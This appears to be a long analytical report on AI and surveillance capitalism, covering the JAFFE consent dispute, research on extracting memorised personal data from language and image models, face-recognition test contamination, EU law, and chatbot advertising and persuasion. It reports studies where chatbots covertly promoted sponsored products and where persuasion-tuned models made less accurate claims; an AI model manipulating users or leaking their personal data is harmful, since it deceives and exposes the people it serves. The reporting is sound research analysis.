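"Excavating AI" uses JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, to explain how a training set is put together. It says that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumes there are six emotions and a fixed link between a woman's face and her feelings. Michael Lyons, who helped create JAFFE, answers that its creators claimed none of this. A file that comes with the pictures warns that every expression is a mixture and that the label records only what the volunteer was asked to pose. The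 ratings support him, since fear got the highest score in only 25 per cent of the pictures in which a woman was posing fear. In a later study, 82 per cent of Japanese participants saw anger in one of the poses, but only 34 per cent of Americans did.

Lyons is right about JAFFE's origins, but Crawford and Paglen have a better case about its later use. Zhang's network learned from the labels, so it was being trained to output "fear" for faces in which most observers saw something else, and a warning in a text file does not prevent that.

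His more serious charge is about consent. The exhibition displayed more than a hundred JAFFE pictures, and nobody had asked the women or the researchers. The terms of use allowed limited reproduction in scholarly articles, but not display in a gallery. Crawford and Paglen had covered the faces in their essay's ImageNet examples, yet the essay's website used a JAFFE volunteer's face as its icon for more than eleven months. The face appeared automatically whenever someone shared the link, including in a tweet by Crawford about the lack of consent in scraped datasets.

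Lyons also says that the project had "an uncanny resemblance" to surveillance capitalism, because Crawford and Paglen took free material from the internet, as a surplus resource, and turned it into something for the art world and the media to consume. Visitors bought tickets, and the museum bookshop sold a catalogue with JAFFE pictures in it. In January 2020 a second show, "Making Faces", presented the women's faces as looping animations at Maxim's restaurant in Paris, during a Prada event with celebrity guests and food by a Michelin-starred chef. Lyons adds that Crawford and Paglen may say the project was for the public's benefit, but technology companies say the same about their own work.

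The comparison holds in that the exhibitors used the women's faces without asking, but the rest of Zuboff's definition doesn't fit, because nobody at the Prada Foundation was buying forecasts of what the women would do. Lyons's description would apply equally well to a newspaper that prints a stranger's photograph and sells copies. Opponents of extending the theory can use this as a warning. Once "surveillance capitalism" means getting something valuable out of people's pictures without permission, it covers both the AI industry and the people who put on exhibitions against it, and it no longer explains much about either.

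A milder version of the charge is easier to defend. Moravec (2024) writes in *Training Humans Not Machines* that art about AI is "complicit with economic production", because artists must compete for attention inside the economy they criticise. She also thinks such art has value when it explains the industry to outsiders, and that its financial weight is negligible compared with the industry's.

### What happened to the women

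Visitors, journalists and professional photographers took pictures of the exhibits, and the women's faces spread to Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and news sites. The picture agency Getty Images offered for sale a photograph that clearly showed one of the volunteers, by then a successful professional with a public role. She was shocked when Lyons told her. It took him several days of emails and international phone calls to get Getty to remove it, and he could not undo most of the pictures' spread elsewhere. A production company asked him for permission to show the pictures in a Netflix documentary and showed them without getting it.

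Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who saw their own face or one they knew in the exhibition could have it removed. She called this "a freedom and a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist". Lyons replies that consent means nothing unless it comes beforehand. He adds that IBM made much the same promise about Diversity in Faces, a scraped dataset that Crawford and Paglen condemn in their essay. To request removal, a volunteer from Kyushu would also have had to know about the exhibition in Milan.

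The Prada Foundation told Lyons in August 2020 that the exhibitions counted as non-commercial scientific research. That is hard to accept for the party at Maxim's. Lyons (2021) gives his account of the dispute in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*. He first wrote to Paglen in November 2019 and received a vague answer nearly two weeks later. He let the exhibition run, hoping it would be an isolated incident. In September 2021 Paglen called him a harasser and a phrenologist on Twitter, and accused him of trying to stop Paglen from showing and publishing work. Lyons says he had only asked galleries and publishers to take the women's pictures down. Because he was involved in the dispute, his version of the private exchanges needs some caution.

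A journal's decision supports Lyons on two points. *AI & Society* published "Excavating AI" in June 2021, and its publisher, Springer Nature, investigated after he complained. That November, Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021) announced that the editor had removed a figure over "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The correction did not mention their other claims about what the dataset assumed. The essay's website still carried the sentence about JAFFE's purpose in August 2026.

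Crawford and Paglen's best defence comes from their discussion of ImageNet and the Microsoft celebrity dataset elsewhere in their essay. When a dataset disappears, they argue, the models trained on it remain, and researchers can no longer find out where those models' faults came from. This is a good reason to let researchers examine the pictures under supervision, but not to hang volunteers' faces in a gallery, especially as covering the faces would have been easy.

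Lyons made the progress he did because JAFFE had terms of use. He knew who the women were and what they had agreed to, so he could show a journal and a picture agency that the use of the images went beyond that agreement. The people in MegaFace had no such agreement to cite, and most did not know they were in a dataset.

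## How much a trained model keeps about the people in its data

Most people in MegaFace did not know about the dataset, so they have reason to care what a model trained on their faces still holds. The dispute over Zuboff's theory also depends partly on how much models retain about individuals. If a model keeps only general patterns, training resembles reading, and a company that trains on a post about a sister's illness has only learned how people write about illness. If somebody can extract the details of her illness from the model, the company has in effect made a record of her, which is closer to watching. Researchers have tried to measure what models retain since at least 2021, and their results depend heavily on the kind of data, the size of the model and how hard they tried to get the data out.

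### Why a model stores some examples and not others

A model memorises a training example when it stores it closely enough that somebody can recover it. This is a by-product of training, which adjusts the model's weights to make each example more probable. For most text, an adjustment that helps with one sentence also helps with thousands of others. For example, "hospital" is likely to follow "the ambulance took her to the" in anybody's story. But no pattern in the language predicts the last six digits of a phone number, so training can lower the error only by fitting those digits. Unusual details are therefore at risk of being memorised.

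Repetition is the other main cause. If a page appears once in the data, later examples may undo the small change it made to the weights. If 500 websites carry the same page, the program pushes the weights in the same direction 500 times.

A model can store only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so the models must have stored whatever they got right. They held about 3.6 bits per weight. When trained on more and more real text, the models memorised until they were full, then began to generalise and memorised particular examples less.

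If the estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight also holds for a model with 7 billion weights, several times larger than any tested, that model could store about 25 billion bits. Comma, an open model of that size, was trained on about 464 billion tokens, which leaves about a twentieth of a bit for each. It could therefore have kept only a small fraction of its training data, which supports the comparison with reading. But a ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, so the same space could hold more than 700 million of them. The average is therefore very little help in judging whether the model kept a particular person's number.

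The rule about unusual examples also has exceptions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes evidence that near-copies of a passage increase memorisation, as exact copies do, and that models memorise simple text more easily than complicated text.

### What the CommonPool audit found

A model can reveal a person's passport number only if the number was in its data. To learn what such data contains, Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Researchers released this collection of 12.8 billion captioned images in 2023 for training AI models. It consists of captions, links from web archives made between 2014 and 2022, and a script that downloads the pictures from the original websites. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp collections more than 2 million times.

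The dataset's 12.8 billion pictures were too many to look through, so Hong and colleagues used its small version, a random 0.1 per cent sample. About a fifth of the sample's 12.8 million links no longer worked. Software read the text in the images and flagged possible names, numbers and documents, and the researchers checked the flagged items by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and American social security numbers. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

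Hong and colleagues' most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search of their sample produced 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés, cover letters or similar documents that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three details in common, such as job title, city and year of graduation. The sample was a thousandth of the collection, so the best estimate for the whole collection is 168,000 such documents, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 allowing for sampling error. The researchers treat their estimate as a minimum because the search terms were in English and many real people have no public profile to match. Some of the résumés also exposed people who had not applied for anything, including referees and the applicants' children.

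To protect people, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector over the images, and the download script blurs every face it found unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues tested this by running a second detector, sold by Amazon, on 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 854 real human faces. The rest were drawings or mistakes. That rate implies about 109 million images with unblurred faces in the full collection, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

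The first detector had flagged about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it caught most faces. Most of the faces it missed were tiny and hard to recognise. But of the 854 images with missed faces, 48 showed children and 52 came with a name. The collection also lists the position of every face the detector found so that it can be blurred, and anyone could use the same list to extract the faces.

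Hong and colleagues caution that a model may never output the personal information in its training data. They could not tell which commercial models had used CommonPool, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

### Recovering text from language models

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, and they later showed that larger models memorise more, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. A team that included Carlini has since recovered personal information from ChatGPT. It is harder to determine how often models reveal such information and whose they reveal.

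The usual test gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. Few ordinary users do that, so in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared this test with gentler prompts. They used three models whose training data is entirely public, so they could search all of it for every passage the models produced. They collected 10,000 outputs for each combination of model and kind of prompt, and counted those with at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data.

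| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences that were not in the training data | 0.4–0.9% |
| New sentences on subjects close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The top figure comes from OLMo 3, the largest of the three. Most of what the models copied without a prompt was software licences, code, templates and old newspaper notices. These passages usually occurred many times in the training data, as the account of repetition predicts. But Barmina and colleagues also found that 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a copied passage that occurred only once in the data. They did not report how many of those passages were about people, and they tested models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots.

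The 50-token minimum guards against coincidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), cited by Barmina and colleagues, reports that a model completed ten-token passages it had never seen about a quarter as often as ones from its training data. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.02 per cent for unseen passages and 0.74 per cent for training passages. Because of the minimum, the table can't show whether a model reveals phone numbers, which are much shorter.

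Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models of up to 13 billion weights for memorised personal information in 32 languages. They gave each model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers.

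Luo and colleagues then checked how much of each answer was already in the prompt. If a page mentions Anna Berg and her address is anna.berg@gmail.com, a model that was never trained on the address might still guess it. Many of the phone numbers came after a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers counted only cases where less than half the answer was in the prompt, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. The models also did about as well on addresses that had never been in their training data as on those that had. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mistook good guesses for memorized data.

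This is the best evidence for the comparison with reading, but I would not apply it to the largest models. Luo and colleagues did not try specialised attacks, and bigger models memorise more. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no phone numbers and very few email addresses in models that generate text by a different method, but those models were smaller still. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984*.

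A low leakage rate can still affect a fair number of people. When Luo and colleagues asked the largest model to list phone numbers, 2,074 of those it produced were real. These made up under 0.3 per cent of its output, and some may have been company lines or coincidences. They call such leakage negligible, which is reasonable as an estimate of the risk to any one person but less reassuring to someone whose private number was listed.

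A model is much less likely to reproduce the post about an illness than Orwell's novel, which is widely quoted online. According to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), models are bad at reconstructing information about rarely mentioned people and may make up details about them. So a chatbot asked about the sister in the post will probably not repeat it, but it might invent an illness for her.

### Image generators

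Image generators have copied some of their training pictures almost exactly. Hong and colleagues cite work that recovered more than a thousand from several models. Experiments with small models in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) suggest that copying depends on how many pictures a model is trained on and for how long. Models trained on 100 or 200 pictures stored their whole training sets. A model trained on 500 copied a training picture in about a fifth of its outputs, and a model trained on 1,000 copied none. Training the 1,000-picture model for three times as long produced 24 copies of 21 pictures.

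The threshold is therefore not a fixed number. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) describes models trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. Copies made up 29.2 per cent of one model's outputs, even though it was trained on 10,000 photographs. The model copied typical faces earlier in training than unusual ones, the reverse of what the phone number example would suggest, so a person can't count on an ordinary face for protection.

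Commercial generators learn from far more pictures than that, so repetition probably matters more for them. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added duplicates to a training set and found that the model memorised the duplicated pictures. Its test could barely tell pictures the model had seen once from pictures it had never seen, scoring 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. A family photograph posted once is probably fairly safe from copying, unlike a news picture that hundreds of sites have reprinted.

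### Faces inside and outside the training data

A face recognition model does not produce pictures, but researchers can test whether it finds people more easily if they were in its training data. In a 2020 experiment by Dulhanty and Wong, the difference was slight. The model ranked the right person first 79.71 per cent of the time for people in the data and 75.73 per cent for people outside it. It placed the right person in the top ten 90.82 and 86.58 per cent of the time, respectively. Dulhanty and Wong sorted people into the two groups by name, so anyone listed under a different spelling would have landed in the wrong group, which would make the true gap a little larger.

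Staying out of a training set is therefore poor protection, since the model still found people outside it three times out of four. They are exposed because their photographs are in the gallery, the separate collection of known faces that the operator searches. Dulhanty and Wong had to add a photograph of each person to the gallery before the model could find anyone. A police force can do the same with a driving licence photograph, whether or not the person's face was used to train a model.

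Later researchers have mostly studied how having the same people in training and test data affects measured accuracy. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found that 47 per cent of the people in a standard test were also in a widely used training set. They retrained six face recognition methods with and without those people, and including them raised measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

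The effect is much larger than that small average at the settings that matter in practice. Operators set a system's threshold, the degree of resemblance at which it declares a match, so that strangers rarely match. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on about 2 million people, using the same cleaned copy of Microsoft's celebrity faces that had trained Dulhanty and Wong's model. Their check flagged 88.6 per cent of the people in the test as also being in the training data. They then removed the flagged people from the test without changing the model. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the model missed 3.6 times as many true matches as before. At one in a million, it missed 13.9 times as many. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

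Training pushes the faces it uses far apart, so the model seldom rates two people from the training data as similar. Tests full of such people therefore produce few false matches, which makes a lenient threshold look safe. For this reason, people in the training data are not necessarily 13.9 times easier to find. The flags are also imperfect, since a hand check of 100 flagged people from a different test confirmed only 69.2 per cent.

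The result is also worrying for people outside the data, but for a different reason. A police force that trusted the overly favourable test would set its threshold too low, and strangers would match one another more often than it expected. People outside the data would then be somewhat harder to recognise correctly and more likely to be mistaken for someone else.

### Is the model itself personal data?

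If a trained model counts as personal data, European law gives the people whose data it contains rights over the model, and its developer needs a legal basis for using it. If the model is anonymous, the law does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful, unless the operator handles personal data in some other way.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights do not extend to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a different view that December in *Opinion 28/2024*. It thinks information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though no readable record exists there. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to judge each one.

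A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of getting such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model built to imitate one person's voice from recordings cannot count as anonymous.

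The results of Luo and colleagues would help a developer argue that its model passes, while the recovery of personal information from ChatGPT would weaken that argument. But the EDPB wants the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough if the model reliably reveals a few people's details. Wrong guesses may also count, because the board includes inaccurate data that a model infers about someone, which could cover an illness wrongly attributed to the sister.

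The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models leaves regulators plenty of room to disagree. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and predicted that national regulators would diverge.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation able to identify the people behind it, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to do so. If judges apply that to AI, the same weights might be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. In November 2025 two courts had to decide, in copyright cases, whether a model contains the material it was trained on. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the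 weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not a copy of the pictures used to train it.

The legal question also leaves out most of the people a face recognition model affects. Such a model might reveal nothing about the people in its training data, and so pass the EDPB's tests, while police use it to identify people who aren't in that data. European law would still cover the photographs police add to the gallery and the ones they search with.

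### A result that would settle the point

The clearest way to find out what a model has kept about a person is to train it once with her data and once without, then compare the two versions. If both can give her phone number, neither had to memorise it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that retraining a commercial model to test every passage would be far too expensive.

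A cheaper test of how much a model keeps would use invented people. Before training a large chatbot, its developer could write short accounts of several thousand of them, each with an address, a phone number and an illness. It would put a random half into the training data, some once and others a hundred times, and keep the rest out. Independent testers would then use the strongest methods they know to try to recover the details of all of them. Their success with the people left out would show how much they could get by guessing.

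Outside researchers can also audit a finished model. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares random-looking strings already in the training data with new strings in the same format. But auditors need to know what was in the data, and companies rarely tell them.

The results for invented people who appeared in the data only once would matter most, since most private individuals also appear only once. If testers could recover no more about them from the largest models than about the people left out, the comparison with reading would hold for ordinary people's posts and chats. If they recovered clearly more, the comparison would fail, and a company that trains on people's conversations would be keeping records of them.

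## Whether AI companies sell predictions about their users and steer them

In Zuboff's theory, a surveillance capitalist collects data about people, sells predictions about them to other businesses, and has some power to change what they do. A company that only keeps records of everyone's conversations doesn't qualify. Until recently, most chatbot companies barely sold predictions, because their customers paid for the chatbot itself. OpenAI moved closer to Zuboff's description on 9 February 2026, when it began testing ads in ChatGPT.

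### Who pays

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 孙 (2026) reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said businesses and consumers each supplied about half. Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff or pay by usage to run OpenAI's models inside their own software. Consumer revenue comes from subscriptions and ads.

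Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. It was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Such a rate scales a short period's income up to a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates it. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, based on figures in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Advertising therefore made up 4 to 6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 99 per cent of Google's in 2004.

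The gap is wider per person. Nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it. If the consumer half of third-quarter revenue was $5 billion, and perhaps $250 million of that came from ads, each paying user brought in roughly $190 a year. The other 1.1 billion brought in less than $3 each a year, even at the Cyber Monday pace, though some live in countries where ChatGPT has no ads. For now, OpenAI gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by showing that person ads.

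Anthropic is further from Zuboff's model. It took in about $17 billion in the same quarter, more than OpenAI, although according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In February 2026 Anthropic said Claude would stay ad-free. An objection to Anthropic training on a conversation about a sister's illness therefore can't rest on the sale of predictions to advertisers.

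Advertising already pays for most of what Google and Meta do. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put Google's advertising business at $265 billion a year. By then, Google had added ads to the AI-written summaries above its search results, but not to Gemini, its separate chatbot app.

OpenAI has strong reasons to move in their direction. More than nine in ten of its weekly users pay nothing, and Forlini cites a report that it expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year. Its advertising revenue grew from nothing to a rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, John Battelle (2026), who wrote a book about Google's rise, doubts that this is the same story again but thinks OpenAI is hoping for a sequel.

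### How OpenAI chooses an ad

When someone on ChatGPT's free plan asks for help choosing a mattress, a labelled mattress ad may appear below the answer. The advertising system runs separately from the model that writes the answer, and OpenAI promises on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that advertisers cannot change what ChatGPT says.

ChatGPT's ad system starts with the current conversation and the user's rough location and language. If the user has personalised ads switched on, it can also draw on past chats, ChatGPT's stored "memory" of the user and which ads the user has hidden or clicked. It then ranks the eligible ads by several factors, including their relevance and how much each advertiser has bid.

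Money's role in that ranking has become more visible since the launch. OpenAI said in February, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that it would put the most relevant ad first when several advertisers competed. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or bid for a result, such as a purchase. OpenAI therefore has to estimate how likely the user is to act, as the search company did in the shoe auction, and this is a behavioural futures market in the same loose sense as Google's.

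OpenAI has also begun collecting information from outside the chatbot. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes its "Pixel" as an important foundation of the advertising business. A pixel is a piece of code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, so OpenAI can learn whether a person who saw a mattress ad later bought the mattress. The same announcement mentions "custom audiences", groups that advertisers usually build from their own customer lists. In February, OpenAI had promised safeguards against narrow targeting. Custom audiences don't necessarily break that promise, since a list can be very long, but they let advertisers target particular people instead of a topic.

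OpenAI says it never sells users' data to advertisers and shows them only totals such as views and clicks. Zuboff's answer to the same assurance from Google applies here too, since a company can keep users' conversations to itself and still earn money from what they reveal. OpenAI also says it shares identifiers, including internet addresses and scrambled email addresses, with marketing partners so that it can advertise its own products to users elsewhere. Some American state laws treat this as targeted advertising, and users can opt out.

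### What users can refuse

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts people see. The assistant is built into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and smart glasses. Fortune (2025) reported that people could opt out only by not using the assistant, so in this respect Meta went further than OpenAI.

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
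|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Below answers, for adults on the Free and Go plans | In the user's feeds |
| Conversations used | The current one, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on | Chats with the assistant from 16 December 2025 onwards |
| Sensitive subjects | No ads near health, mental health or politics | Meta says it does not use chats about health, politics, religion, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership |
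| What users can refuse | Personalisation, or all ads in return for fewer free messages | Nothing, short of not using the assistant |
| Places treated differently | No personalised ads at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | EU, UK and South Korea left out at launch |

The exceptions for Meta come from MacRumors (2025). TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* added that Meta would leave out WhatsApp conversations "for now".

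Meta says it leaves conversations about sensitive subjects such as illness out of ad selection altogether. OpenAI promises to keep ads away from such conversations, but its help page does not promise that they won't influence an ad shown elsewhere, such as beside a recipe the next day. Both companies must analyse a conversation to learn that it concerns illness before they can apply their rules. OpenAI also analyses users' behaviour to protect children. It predicts whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the hours when they use ChatGPT and the subjects they discuss, and gives up income by not showing ads to those it estimates are under 18.

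OpenAI gives users a real choice about ad personalisation. Someone who turns it off still sees a mattress ad when asking about mattresses, but the ad does not depend on last month's chats. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before it personalises any ads. This protects users much better than a setting they must switch off, since many people never open a settings page.

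Ads based only on the current conversation resemble Google's early search ads, which relied mostly on search terms. Zuboff would probably still object, because the company uses the person's question to serve an advertiser. But the objection is weaker than for ads based on stored histories, because people know what they just typed and can see the ad next to it.

### A market in plans

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, both then at the University of Cambridge, predicted this kind of business shortly before it arrived. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), they argue that companies will move from competing for people's attention to competing for information about what people intend to do. Doc Searls, a writer on marketing, had earlier used "intention economy" to describe a more hopeful market, in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete to supply it on the customers' terms.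 Chaudhary and Penn think chatbot companies, rather than customers, will control those announcements.

The argument is that people reveal more by talking than by clicking. When someone searches for "mattress", the search company has to guess the rest. In a conversation, the same person may explain that they are moving in March, have $600 and need something firm because of a bad back. If they leave out the budget, the chatbot can ask for it. A company could then sell access to that plan while the person is still forming it, and influence it through the same conversation. Chaudhary and Penn imagine an assistant that remembers somebody feeling overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket. They expect the same methods to apply to voting as well as shopping.

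Much of their evidence is what companies had said and built, such as OpenAI's 2023 request for training data that expresses human intention and Apple's tools that let apps predict what a user may do next. This evidence shows what companies hoped to do, and little else was available in 2024. OpenAI has since told advertisers nearly the same thing, writing that people explain to ChatGPT "what matters to them, and the constraints they face", and that discovery and decision "come together in a single experience". The first part of the prediction, that companies would earn money from plans people reveal in conversation, has come true on a small scale.

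The second part, that they would shape the plans, is harder to establish. A shop that knew about the $600 budget could also raise its price to match, which is the use of data that Kapczynski emphasises. Under OpenAI's present rules, the shop learns the budget only if the user messages it directly through the ad.

People might also tell a chatbot more than they would tell a search engine because it seems like company. Users of Replika, an app that offers artificial friends and partners, form strong attachments, and when its maker removed sexual content, some of them compared the change to a lobotomy. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (Olof-Ors and Smit, 2025) argues that human-like design benefits surveillance capitalism because such relationships yield more, and more reliable, personal data, and because people will be less inclined to support regulating something they are fond of.

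Their argument is plausible for companion apps, but it rests largely on studies of other technology, including the effect of heavy internet use on concentration, and they accept that it is too early for reliable findings about AI and the brain. People also disclose personal information to chatbots they feel no affection for. Someone with a tax problem, for example, will describe their income because the answer depends on it.

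### Doctorow's objection

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff makes a basic mistake about steering by believing what the companies tell their customers. Companies that sell advertising have a strong incentive to exaggerate their power over people, and critics who base their warnings on these companies' claims repeat any exaggeration in them.

Doctorow accepts that personal data helps advertisers find people such as the runners in the shoe auction. But he thinks most of what looks like mind control is this kind of targeting, which doesn't make anybody take up running. He adds that methods of persuasion become less effective as people get used to them. He attributes the control that companies do have over behaviour to monopoly. If nearly everyone uses Google and few people look past the first page of results, Google can influence which shoe shop you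 visit without understanding your psychology.

OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT ads are a good example of sales talk. The company reports that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. That figure is almost meaningless as a measure of the ads' influence, since some of those customers would have bought anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies were complaining publicly that the ads weren't performing, days before OpenAI announced its billion-dollar rate.

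Measuring an ad's influence requires withholding it from a random group of people and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) used such tests with data on more than 70,000 advertisers. It compared ads that Meta aimed at likely buyers, using records from advertisers' own websites and apps, with ads that Meta aimed at likely clickers, using only what people did on its services. Without the outside records, the median cost of gaining one extra customer rose by roughly a third, and small advertisers lost more than large ones.

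Some of the team had worked at Meta, which benefits from a finding that its data is valuable. Even so, the result counts partly against both Zuboff and Doctorow. Personal data clearly helped the ads win customers who would not otherwise have bought. But one would expect a saving of that size from better targeting. Ads without the outside data still worked, though they cost more, and nothing in the result suggests that a company with enough data can make people buy whatever it likes. The small effect in the earlier study of psychologically targeted ads is consistent with this.

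### How well chatbots persuade

Those experiments tested ads, which people mostly ignore. A chatbot can answer objections, and researchers have found that this makes a substantial difference.

Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, arguing online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants reported their views before and after. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the debates in which the two differed in persuasiveness. The odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's side were 81 per cent higher than against a human without the details. Without them, GPT-4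 was about as persuasive as people were.

This supports Zuboff less strongly than it seems to. The 81 per cent compares GPT-4 with a human opponent, not GPT-4 with and without personal details, so it doesn't by itself show that the six ordinary facts made the difference. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 per cent.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, reports an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers tried several ways of giving a model personal information and training it to use that information. On average, this moved people's opinions by only about half a point more on a 100-point scale than using no personal information. Other changes had far larger effects. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised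 a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use plenty of facts and evidence raised it by 27 per cent. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points.

Chats with the models were between 40 and just over 50 per cent more persuasive than a written message on the same subject. More than a third of the chats' effect remained a month later. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

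Chatbots have also shifted voters' attitudes during real campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

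These findings weaken Zuboff's link between collecting more data and changing what people do. The British experiment suggests that a chatbot can change people's opinions considerably while knowing almost nothing about them, and that personal details add little. If that holds generally, a company that wants a more persuasive chatbot has reason to train the model further but little reason to keep anyone's chat history.

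This result may not hold generally. Participants in these studies agreed to have a conversation about politics, and the researchers measured opinions, not purchases or votes. Participants also supplied few details compared with what a year of someone's chats would contain. An assistant with a record of a user's fear of debt, and of which arguments worked last time, might be more persuasive. The models are also old by now, and in the British experiment larger models were somewhat more persuasive than smaller ones.

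### When the answer is the advertisement

Shopping is closer to Zuboff's concern. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked about 2,000 people to choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which gave sponsored books prominent places, 22 per cent of people chose one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected from random choice. When the chatbot had instructions to promote those books, 61 per cent chose one. Most people did not notice the promotion, and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

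The choice was small, and people may be easier to steer towards an unfamiliar novel than towards a mortgage. But the effect is very large by the standards of advertising, and it didn't require detailed data about anyone. The chatbot controlled which books people heard about and how it described them. Doctorow's explanation fits this better than Zuboff's, since the power came from controlling people's access to the alternatives. Feldman and colleagues describe how a chatbot could have this kind of control on a larger scale. One that helps somebody design a house could also find the builder, take a share of the payment and cut off builders who displease the company. They don't test whether this will happen, and ordinary intermediaries such as travel websites already do some of it.

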